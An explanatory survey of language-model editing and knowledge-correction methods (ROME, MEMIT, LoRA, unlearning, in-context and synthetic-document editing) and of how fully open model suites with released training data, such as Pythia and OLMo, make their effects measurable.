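# Testing Model Editing and Knowledge Correction on Open Language Models with Known Training Data

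## What it means to edit or correct a model's knowledge

Model editing means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The text has an end date and contains errors, so what the model learns can be outdated or wrong. Retraining it from scratch to correct one fact is rarely practical.

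A model whose training text stops in early 2021 will answer "Boris Johnson" when asked who the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is. By April 2023, the correct answer was Rishi Sunak. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) opens with this correction. To make it, an engineer could train the model further on the new fact, directly compute a small change to its weights, or put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Knowledge correction is the wider term that covers these and any other method that replaces, updates or removes what a trained model outputs as fact.

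How well a correction works depends partly on the model's training data, which outsiders usually cannot see. Some developers release this data with the model, which makes it possible to compare correction methods more fairly.

### Facts, edits and prompts

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. For example, an outdated fact is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit, written (s, r, o → o∗), keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Here, o∗ is Rishi Sunak. Language models take text as input, so researchers write a prompt template for each relation, such as "The Prime Minister of [subject] is". In this field, a model holds a fact if it completes that prompt with the right object.

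*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit, in practice, as changing the output for one prompt from an old answer to a new one. Everything else people want from an edit concerns how that change spreads, or fails to spread, to other prompts.

The state of the model before the edit also matters. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks. Replacing Johnson is a modification, but the same operation would be an injection for a country whose leader the model cannot name.

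A triple also doesn't include a date. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the "new" answer is now outdated too. The examples below use the facts as of April 2023.

### What counts as a successful edit

| Test | Example prompt | Answer before | Answer wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Generalisation | Who leads the British government? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
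| Specificity, other subject | The Prime Minister of Canada is | Justin Trudeau | Justin Trudeau |
| Specificity, same subject | The capital of the United Kingdom is | London | London |
| Downstream fact | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Two tests are common. The strict test requires the new object to be the model's most probable completion, while the loose test only requires it to be more probable than the old object, P(o∗) > P(o). If an edit raises "Rishi Sunak" to 6 per cent and lowers "Boris Johnson" to 5 per cent, it passes the loose test even if a third completion is more probable than both.

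Generalisation is how often the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded. A model that has only learned one string of words will fail to do this.

Specificity is how well an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged, and the difficulty of the test depends on which unrelated facts it checks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) argues that damage is most likely close to the edited fact. Its test set, CounterFact, therefore checks facts about other subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. If the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the test checks the model's answers about other physicists. CounterFact deliberately uses false statements as edits, because the model may already assign a high probability to a true statement before the edit.

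The usual overall score is the harmonic mean of the three measures, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 100, 90 and 10 would have an ordinary average of 67 but a harmonic mean of about 25.

Downstream facts are a harder case. These are other facts that should change, or become more or less likely, if the model accepts the edited one. Zhong and colleagues test them with chains in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. For example, the United Kingdom's head of government is Johnson, and Johnson's spouse is Carrie Johnson. If an edit changes the first fact, the answer at the end of the chain has to change too.

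Cohen and colleagues call the full set of changes that an edit implies its ripple effect, and they test several kinds. The edit should still hold when the subject goes by another name ("Britain"). The model should be able to combine the edited fact with facts about the new object, as in the marriage question, and with facts that point to the subject, as in "Who heads the government of the country whose capital is London?" The edit should also follow the logic of the relation, so that if one person becomes another's sibling, the reverse holds too. Two further checks test whether the edit changes too much. Where a relation allows several objects, adding one, such as a new sibling, must not delete the existing ones, and the subject's other relations must not change.

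Terms vary between papers. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls efficacy "reliability" and includes both reworded questions and logically dependent ones under "generality". A generality score defined this way is not comparable with one that covers only reworded questions.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a small, chosen set of texts. For an edit, the text is the prompt with its new answer, and each training step adjusts the weights to make "Rishi Sunak" more probable after "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is". This objective doesn't protect other facts, so a constrained version, which Meng and colleagues use as a baseline, limits how much each weight can change.

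LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the shape of the change instead. In the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the original weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can have. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. With d and k both 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for that matrix, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. LoRA applied to every weight matrix can express roughly what full fine-tuning can as the rank approaches that of the full matrix.

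### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (rank-one model editing) computes the weight change from a formula. It relies on a particular view of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward module multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W.

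Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table, in which the input vector k is a key and the output vector Wk is the value stored under it. On this view, the key at the last token of "United Kingdom" identifies the country, and the value carries properties of it, including the name of its prime minister. To find the layers that matter, they add noise to the subject's tokens until the model no longer produces the answer, then restore one internal state at a time to see which restorations recover it.

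The edit itself takes three steps.

1. Find the key k∗ for the subject. ROME records the key at the subject's last token after each of 50 short random openings and takes the average, so that the key does not depend on one context.
2. Find a value v∗ that yields the new answer. An optimiser adjusts this vector, leaving the weights alone, until the model predicts "Rishi Sunak" when v∗ replaces the module's normal output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "United Kingdom is a" close to what they were.
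3. Change W so that k∗ now retrieves v∗, with the least possible disturbance to the keys and values already stored.

Step 3 is a least-squares problem with one exact constraint. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the stored keys and V the matrix of their values. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that minimises the squared error between ŴK and V while satisfying Ŵk∗ = v∗. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

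Here W is the original matrix, and C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance matrix of the keys, meaning that the average key is not subtracted first. The superscript T turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value, v∗, and the value W currently returns for k∗. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that Ŵ returns exactly v∗ for k∗. Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ confirms this, because the denominator cancels and leaves v∗. The added term is a column times a row, which is a matrix of rank one, hence the name.

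The covariance matrix C determines how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. Suppose keys had only two coordinates and the stored keys lay mostly along the first, so that C was diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and let k∗ be (1, 1). The edit would then move the output for the key (1, 0) by about 1 per cent of the gap, and the output for (0, 1), a direction that stored facts hardly use, by about 99 per cent. Without C in the formula, both would move by 50 per cent. Including C therefore reduces the change along directions that many stored facts use. The true stored keys are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

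Each ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction, so "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak" and "Rishi Sunak is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom" require separate edits.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the idea to thousands of edits at once. A batch could cover every head of government who had left office since 2021, provided that no two requests give the same subject and relation different objects. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, describe its objective as a sum of two penalties, one for disturbing the outputs of old keys and one for missing the target values of the new ones. The change to a layer's matrix W₀ that minimises the sum is

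Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, one per column. M₁ holds their target values, and R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the difference between these targets and the current outputs W₀K₁. C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight λ, which sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference in objective as ROME making the new fact an exact constraint, while MEMIT only minimises the error on it. With a single edit in the batch, MEMIT's formula becomes ROME's with 1 added to the denominator of Λ, so the layer moves only part of the way to the target. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap to the target, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on up to the last.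 MEMIT recomputes the keys after each change.

### Unlearning

Sometimes there is no new answer to put in. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, the forget set, while preserving other knowledge, the retain set. If the aim were only that the model stop naming Johnson as prime minister, the forget set would hold questions about the British office with Johnson as the answer, and the retain set might hold questions about other countries' leaders. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the general loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

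L = E[L_forget] + α E[L_retain]

The first E is an average over the forget set and the second an average over the retain set. L_forget rewards the model for losing the target answer, and L_retain, normally the standard training loss, penalises it for getting worse on the retain set. α sets the balance between them. If α is too small, the model forgets far more than intended, and if it is too large, the model may hardly forget at all.

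Methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual loss, so training makes the old answer less probable. SimNPO also lowers the old answer's probability, adjusted for its length, but the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". This differs from losing the fact, since a model can learn to refuse one question and still complete a sentence that contains the answer.

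### In-context editing

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as an editing prompt placed before the question. The shortest version for the running example would be "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak", followed by the user's question.

The best-known version, IKE, adds three kinds of worked examples to the prompt, which *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as copy, update and retain. A copy example repeats a new fact as given, an update example applies it to a reworded question, and a retain example shows a similar but unaffected question with its old answer. The three kinds correspond closely to efficacy, generalisation and specificity. IKE selects examples that resemble the fact being edited. The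 correction lasts only while the text stays in the prompt, and the old fact remains in the weights.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Most research uses it to implant false claims, but the procedure is the same for true ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. For the British example, it would cover when Sunak took office, why his predecessors left, and what followed. A second language model then proposes kinds of document (news reports, textbook chapters, academic papers), comes up with specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them after a critique.

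The training set is 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and the training uses LoRA. Each synthetic document opens with a marker that the model is not trained to produce. The marker and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Apollo Research uses the same name for a method that drops the marker, and in some experiments the web pages, because its researchers wanted the model to bring up the fact more readily.

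A drawback of synthetic document fine-tuning is that every new set of facts needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, try to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. The user then supplies a new fact in that tag, so the method falls between synthetic document fine-tuning and in-context editing.

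### Why a score alone is ambiguous

If an edited model still answers "Boris Johnson" to a reworded question, the cause may be the method. For example, ROME may have changed the wrong layer, or the LoRA rank may have been too low. Trying other settings can test for this.

But the fact may have been unusually hard to change. Johnson's name appears beside "Prime Minister" very often in news text, while the head of government of Tuvalu appears rarely. Krishnan and colleagues hypothesize that a model encodes frequently seen facts more strongly, and they object that most unlearning research treats all facts as equally easy to remove. If they are right, a method's average score depends on the mix of facts in the test, so the scores of two methods tested on different mixes are not directly comparable.

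The training text may also contain conflicting claims. A model trained on text up to 2023 has been trained on articles that name Johnson as prime minister and articles that name Sunak, all in the present tense and many without a visible date. An edit to that model favors one of two claims that already conflict in its training text. Slocum and colleagues sort their test claims by how much they conflict with the training text. The claims range from events after the text ends, which nothing in it contradicts, to claims such as a false law of gravity, which contradict basic science throughout the text. They also point to earlier work suggesting that which of several conflicting claims a model adopts depends on how often each appears or how trustworthy its source looks.

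A model that never learned the name of Sunak's wife will fail the downstream question about marriage however good the edit was, so Zhong and colleagues discard chains containing any link that their main test model cannot recall before editing. Hase and colleagues argue that the right answer is often undefined. For instance, the edit implies that Johnson no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, but not where he lives now. What a model should conclude depends on its other beliefs, which evaluators seldom check, and a bare statement provides no source or context to weigh. Some apparent failures may therefore be reasonable responses to limited evidence.

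High scores need to be interpreted with the same care. If the training text already contained many articles about Sunak's premiership, the model may have given the old and new answers similar probabilities before the edit, so that only a small change was needed.

### Fully open, open-weight and closed models

Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about the training text and how training proceeded, and the developer decides how much of that evidence others can see.

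Outsiders can use a closed model only through a product or programming interface. They can put a new fact in the prompt, and fine-tune the model if the company sells that service. They cannot use ROME or MEMIT, because both methods require reading and changing the weight matrices directly.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download but whose training data the developer has not disclosed. Researchers can run every method described here on such a model and measure exactly how an edit changed its answers, but they can only guess how often the old fact appeared in training or whether the new one was already there. A common guard against forgetting is to replay the original training data. As a reader commented on Apollo Research's notes, this is hard to do exactly if the data is not public.

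A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at known steps of training. Researchers can count the documents that mention the United Kingdom and Johnson together, search for any that name Sunak, and find the checkpoint at which the model first gave the old answer. Krishnan and colleagues chose the fully open OLMo-7B for their work on real-world facts because they could look up such counts. Counting has limits because frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the fame of the people involved, and researchers cannot tell from a single model what would have happened with different data. To find out, they need a controlled suite, which is a set of fully open models that differ in known ways, such as size, training data or length of training, but are otherwise trained alike.

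## What fully open model suites release and which comparisons that allows

### Pythia

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was the first controlled suite made for public research on language models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set three conditions for such a suite. The models and their data had to be public, every model had to train on the same data in a known order, and the design had to stay consistent from the smallest model to the largest. They surveyed existing model families and found none that met all three. For example, GPT-Neo's data was public, but its models had trained on slightly different datasets in different orders.

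Pythia has 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). One model of each size trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. The eight models that trained on the same version of the Pile used the same sequences in the same order.

The training setup favors consistency across models over performance. Every model trained on 1,024 sequences per step, each 2,048 tokens long, although small models usually get smaller batches. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, did vary with model size and is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

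Each model has 154 checkpoints. They cover the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000, by which point the model has trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Researchers can know which dataset a model trained on without knowing which of its documents the model trained on. The Pile holds about 334 billion tokens, and the standard Pythia models trained on only about nine-tenths of them. The deduplicated copy holds 207 billion, and the models that used it went through it about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues therefore released the tokenised data files and a script that rebuilds the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model during training. With these, a researcher can read the contents of every batch.

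Suppose the data loader puts an article about Boris Johnson becoming prime minister in sequence 50,000,000. At 1,024 sequences per step, the model trained on the article near step 48,828 (50,000,000 ÷ 1,024), between the checkpoints at steps 48,000 and 49,000. A researcher can give both checkpoints the prompt "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" and see whether the probability of "Boris Johnson" rose between them.

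A rise would not prove that this article caused it, because the model trained on 1,024,000 sequences (about 2.1 billion tokens) between the two checkpoints, and other articles among them may have reported the same news. To compare checkpoints that are closer together, the researcher could restart training at step 48,000 with the original batches and save the model just before and just after it trains on the article. An exact restart also requires the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that the training program stores alongside the weights. Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the article and the 1,023 other sequences in the same step.

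### The OLMo family

Pythia's models are weak by current standards, and its training text ends in 2020. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the longest-running effort to release newer models with the same degree of access. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first release, names the relationship between training data and capabilities as one of the questions the release should help researchers study. Ai2's *Open Language Model* lists the full training text, Dolma, and more than 500 checkpoints per model, one for every 1,000 steps.

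OLMo 2 came in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and had a separate mid-training stage, a shorter period of training on selected text. This stage complicates working out when the model saw a given document, which can be done for Pythia. In that stage, the team trained the 7-billion model three times on the same 50 billion tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the three resulting sets of weights, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B*. A document from that stage therefore has three positions in the training order, and the final model is not the endpoint of any single run. Documents are easier to place at the start of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion model, spaced 1,000 steps apart and covering about its first 76 billion tokens.

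Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. It comes in two sizes, and its base training has three stages. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | Main text | Tokens, 7B model | Tokens, 32B model | Source pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Mid-training | High-quality pretraining text, maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions, instructions | 100 billion | Two runs of 100 billion, then merged | 2 trillion |
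| Long-context extension | Long documents and mid-training text | 50 billion | 100 billion | 640 billion |

A fact can appear in different forms at different training stages, such as ordinary prose during pretraining and a question with its answer during mid-training. If the model answers better afterwards, it may have learned the fact more firmly, or it may only have had practice with questions. Checkpoints from each stage let a researcher test the fact in both forms before and after mid-training.

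Ai2 released both the source pools for Olmo 3 and the mixes it drew from them. A mix is the text the model trained on, and it can leave out some documents in the pool and repeat others. Researchers therefore need the mix to count how often the model trained on a fact.

Further training turns the base models into versions that follow instructions or write out their reasoning. Ai2 also released the data for this training and models from its separate steps. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, lists a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference tuning and the finished Instruct model. A researcher could apply the same edit to each of these models to test whether a method that works on a base model still works on an assistant.

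The Olmo 3 release is complete enough for others to repeat much of the training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining and mid-training from scratch on Google's chips and software, and matched the original on held-out measures. Ai2's team is among the authors, so the check was not fully independent.

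In 2026 Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces three of every four attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. Ai2 released its newest language models, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026, and they use a similar design. Olmicro has five base models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents Olmicro as an update of Pythia's approach and notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a common test of academic knowledge.

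All five models go through the same three training stages, and together they have 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Ai2's download page, *Olmicro*, also offers the full training state for restarting a run. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight current GPUs, so some university groups could retrain it completely. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

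### Other fully open families

The suite closest in scale is K2-Horizon, which the LLM360 project released in November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models with a combined 380 checkpoints. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The smaller uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters at a time, and the larger uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion. Four of the six models, including the smaller mixture-of-experts model, share one pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and two pairs of models were trained on identical batches.

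The K2-Horizon checkpoints are far apart. The four models that share a corpus have 68 to 70 checkpoints each, spread over all stages of training. Even if all of them came from pretraining, they would be more than 300 billion tokens apart on average, compared with 2.1 billion in Pythia. A researcher can compare early and late states of a K2-Horizon model, but cannot use its saved checkpoints to determine when a single article affected it.

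*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their training continued from the Apertus 1.0 checkpoints, so a full account of their training text has to include the text used for Apertus 1.0. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, according to Ai2. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) uses the published checkpoints of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

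| Family | Parameters | Training data | Checkpoints | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B, 375B | 5 to 22 trillion pretraining tokens, released; pipelines for later stages | 36 to 70 per model | Apache 2.0; web text under CC BY 4.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | Pipelines that prepare the data | Intermediate checkpoints | Apache 2.0 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2 trillion tokens | Intermediate checkpoints | Apache 2.0 |

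Pythia and Olmo 3 are released under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets researchers publish the models they have edited. To count how often facts appear in the training data, researchers are better served by the text itself than by the pipeline that produced it, because rerunning the pipeline may not reproduce the same words, particularly where a language model wrote some of them.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford, has released base models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with detailed accounts of their training. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters was in training on 18 trillion tokens.

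Documentation is uneven even among fully open releases. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. The 14 that they class as open-source or reproducible met 16 criteria on average, and the 27 open-weight releases met about 5. All 14 provided their training code and enough information to replicate the data. But none of them met the criterion for reporting which languages the text contains, and only three met the criterion for reporting its subject domains.

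Newer releases do not always disclose more. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 each met 17 criteria, but Olmo 3 gained three and lost three others, one of which was disclosing the other models it depends on. Researchers with the training text can fill some of these gaps by doing their own counts, but they can't identify an undisclosed dependency that way.

### Counting a fact in a corpus

Reading six trillion tokens for each question would be too slow, so tools such as infini-gram first build an index. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of "Boris Johnson" are next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the search range, then calculates the count from their places in the list. For six trillion tokens, each of the two searches takes about 43 halvings.

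This gives an exact count of a phrase, but a fact can be worded in many ways. The usual substitute is to count how often the subject and object occur close together. Infini-gram can do this by combining phrases in a query. WIMBD, the corpus-analysis tool that Ai2 supplied with the first OLMo, can also produce such counts.

To study trivia questions, Biderman and colleagues counted the training sequences that contained all the important names from each question and its answer. They included only text that the model had trained on by a given checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy became correlated with these co-occurrence counts after about step 65,000, roughly 45 per cent of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models.

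Co-occurrence counts both overcount and undercount statements of a fact. A 2017 article about Boris Johnson as foreign secretary adds to the count for (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) without stating that fact. A report that "the PM" addressed Parliament adds nothing, even if the context makes clear who he was. The count also depends on the window of text used. A Pythia sequence can hold well over a thousand words and may join unrelated documents, so two names in the same sequence may be unrelated.

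Synthetic text also makes it harder to count how often a fact appears in the training data. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, including rewritten text, and a rewrite can repeat a fact in words that an exact search misses. Such counting errors probably matter little when a researcher compares facts with ten mentions against facts with ten thousand, but they could easily reverse the order of two facts with similar counts.

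### Comparing sizes and architectures

Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. A researcher who makes the same edit in several of them can therefore rule out differences in training text as a confounder, which is a factor that varies with model size and could explain the result instead. If ROME works on the 12-billion-parameter model and fails on the 410-million-parameter one, the reason cannot be that the larger model was trained on more articles about the fact, or trained on them later.

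The main remaining confounder is how well each model had learned the fact before the edit. On Biderman and colleagues' trivia questions, accuracy improved during training mainly in the larger models. The same edit request may therefore replace a fact that a large model had already learned but add a new fact to a small model. Testing only facts that models of every size already answer correctly would help, but these are likely to be common facts, so the results may not apply to rare ones.

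Pythia models of different sizes also differ in depth, from 6 to 36 layers. ROME edits one layer, so the researcher has to choose that layer separately for each size. Poor results from a badly chosen layer could be mistaken for an effect of size.

The newer suites hold less constant across model sizes than Pythia does. Olmicro's pretraining grows from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so a difference between the two could come from size or from training on twelve times as many tokens. Matching them at 423 billion tokens would mean comparing a model at the end of pretraining with one about 8 per cent of the way through. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained with twice the batch size and twice the peak learning rate of the smaller one, and it stopped pretraining earlier. The K2-Horizon pairs that trained on identical batches come closer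 to Pythia's standard at a more modern scale.

Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B allow a comparison between architectures because they use the same data recipe. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) matches 30 pairs of their checkpoints by training step. The shared recipe and matched steps remove most differences in data, but not in ability. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) finds the hybrid slightly but consistently better, so the hybrid may also know more of the test facts before any edit.

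Comparing the K2-Horizon models with 32 and 36 billion parameters would test ROME and MEMIT more directly, because both methods edit feed-forward modules. In most layers, the 36-billion model splits this module into 100 small experts and routes each token to eight of them, plus one that it always uses. An edit to one expert might have no effect when the model routes a reworded question to others. But this model also has a new form of attention, so a difference in editing scores would not show that the experts caused it.

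### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints from one training run share their architecture, size, starting weights and data order, so they differ only in how much training they have had. A researcher can edit the same fact in the checkpoints from steps 20,000 and 140,000 to see whether the training between them affects the edit.

But by the later step, the model has also trained on more statements of the fact and is better at language in general, and the learning rate has usually fallen (in Olmo 3 7B, it ends pretraining at a tenth of its peak). If the edit becomes harder, any of these changes could be the reason.

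One way to separate them is to add a control group of facts whose mentions all come before the first checkpoint. If those facts become harder to edit by the same amount, further exposure is not the cause. This requires knowing where each fact appears in the training order. The LMEnt suite makes that easier by labelling the people, places and other entities mentioned in its training text.

How recently a model trained on a text may matter less than one would expect. Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether the models produced the next 32 exactly. The sequences that passed were spread almost evenly across training. This test measures only word-for-word recall, and a model can store a fact without being able to reproduce any sentence that states it.

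### Comparing facts by frequency

A researcher can also use a single checkpoint and compare facts that appeared often in training with facts that appeared rarely. This keeps the model, its general ability and its learning rate the same for every fact, but the facts still differ in ways other than frequency. Frequent facts involve more famous people and appear in more kinds of source and in more varied wording. Any of these differences could explain an association between frequency and editing difficulty.

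Pythia's two versions of the Pile partly avoid this problem because the same fact can appear more often in one than in the other. For example, one fact might appear in a thousand near-identical copies of a news agency story, and another in a thousand articles written by different people. Deduplication would remove nearly all mentions of the first fact and keep most mentions of the second. A researcher could then test whether deduplication made the first fact easier to edit relative to the second.

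The comparison is confounded because the deduplicated models trained on their text in a different order and went through about 45 per cent of it twice, so only some facts got a second exposure. Biderman and colleagues recommend taking counts from the data loader, which includes those repeats.

### Comparing models with and without a given text

Comparing a model trained on a text with one that was not is the most direct test of what the text contributed, but it requires training a second model. The simplest approach is to take a checkpoint from before the text appears, restore the optimiser state, and continue training twice, once with the original batches and once with the text replaced by other text of the same length. Ai2 lists branching from a checkpoint to test a different recipe among the intended uses of Olmicro. Biderman and colleagues did something similar when they retrained Pythia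 models with altered pronouns, and the Hubble suite provides paired models that differ by inserted text.

Comparing two models whose training text differs only in whether it includes a fact removes the confounder in frequency comparisons, where the facts themselves also differ. Saved checkpoints alone don't allow this comparison, because a checkpoint from before the article containing the fact has also had less training than one from after it.

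Related text elsewhere in the corpus remains a confounder. Removing one article about Johnson's appointment does little if hundreds of others report it, and a branch that starts at step 48,000 keeps whatever the model learned before then. An invented fact avoids this problem because it appears nowhere else in the corpus. For a real fact, the researcher has to find and remove every paraphrase, and the counting tools will miss some of them. Training runs also vary somewhat by chance, and a single pair of runs is not enough to measure that variation. Few suites include repeated runs, although Stanford's older GPT-2 models, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses, include five runs for each of two sizes.

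## Experiments on small models trained only on invented facts

A researcher who invents the whole training corpus knows every statement in it, how often each one appears, and which facts depend on others. So the researcher can work out what the model should answer after an edit. But the models are tiny, and their training text is not much like ordinary language.

Hase and colleagues built a partly invented corpus in which they could calculate the correct probability for each answer after an edit. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) compared ROME, LoRA and full fine-tuning on tables of random facts. Krishnan and colleagues used invented biographies to study how a fact's frequency affects its removal.

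### Objections to the editing problem

Hase and colleagues used invented data because they thought the editing problem was badly defined. They list twelve objections, several about what a model should conclude from a new fact.

A model's odd answer after an edit could follow from its other beliefs. The raven paradox, an old puzzle about evidence, illustrates how this can happen. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is slight evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects nobody has seen yet. If every raven so far was black and the last unseen object turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple provides almost no evidence. Two people with different estimates of the number of unseen objects can therefore rationally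 draw different conclusions from the same apple.

Some edits leave several possibilities open, such as where Johnson lives after losing office, and philosophers have no agreed way to rank these possibilities. The consequences of editing a central belief are even harder to determine. Making a model accept that the moon is made of cheese would be a good stress test of an editing method, but nobody can list what should follow about the Apollo samples or the history of the solar system.

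Developers may also want a model to accept their corrections and resist false claims from users, but an edit doesn't include information about its source. Working out an edit's consequences also takes computation, and Hase and colleagues found no comparison in which every method had the same computing budget.

Other objections concern the test sets. Suppose biologists discover a new species and an edit tells the model that it is a vertebrate. The probability that it is venomous should change, but experts would disagree about how much, and if their estimates cluster around two different values, the average represents neither group. Many test facts are also vague. For example, CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", while a web search lists 13 professions for him. Most tests also replace true answers with false ones. Earlier work by Hase and others found that inserting a falsehood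 is easier than correcting a mistake, so a high score on such a test may overstate how well a method corrects errors.

The remaining objections concern whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model trained on text by millions of authors may imitate whichever author fits the context, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or the model may be closer to a database, whose maintainers are responsible for keeping it consistent. Even if it does have beliefs, ordinary training on a fixed body of text gives it no practice in revising them, so a few more training steps may not cause anything like revision. However, Hase and colleagues cite some evidence that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative.

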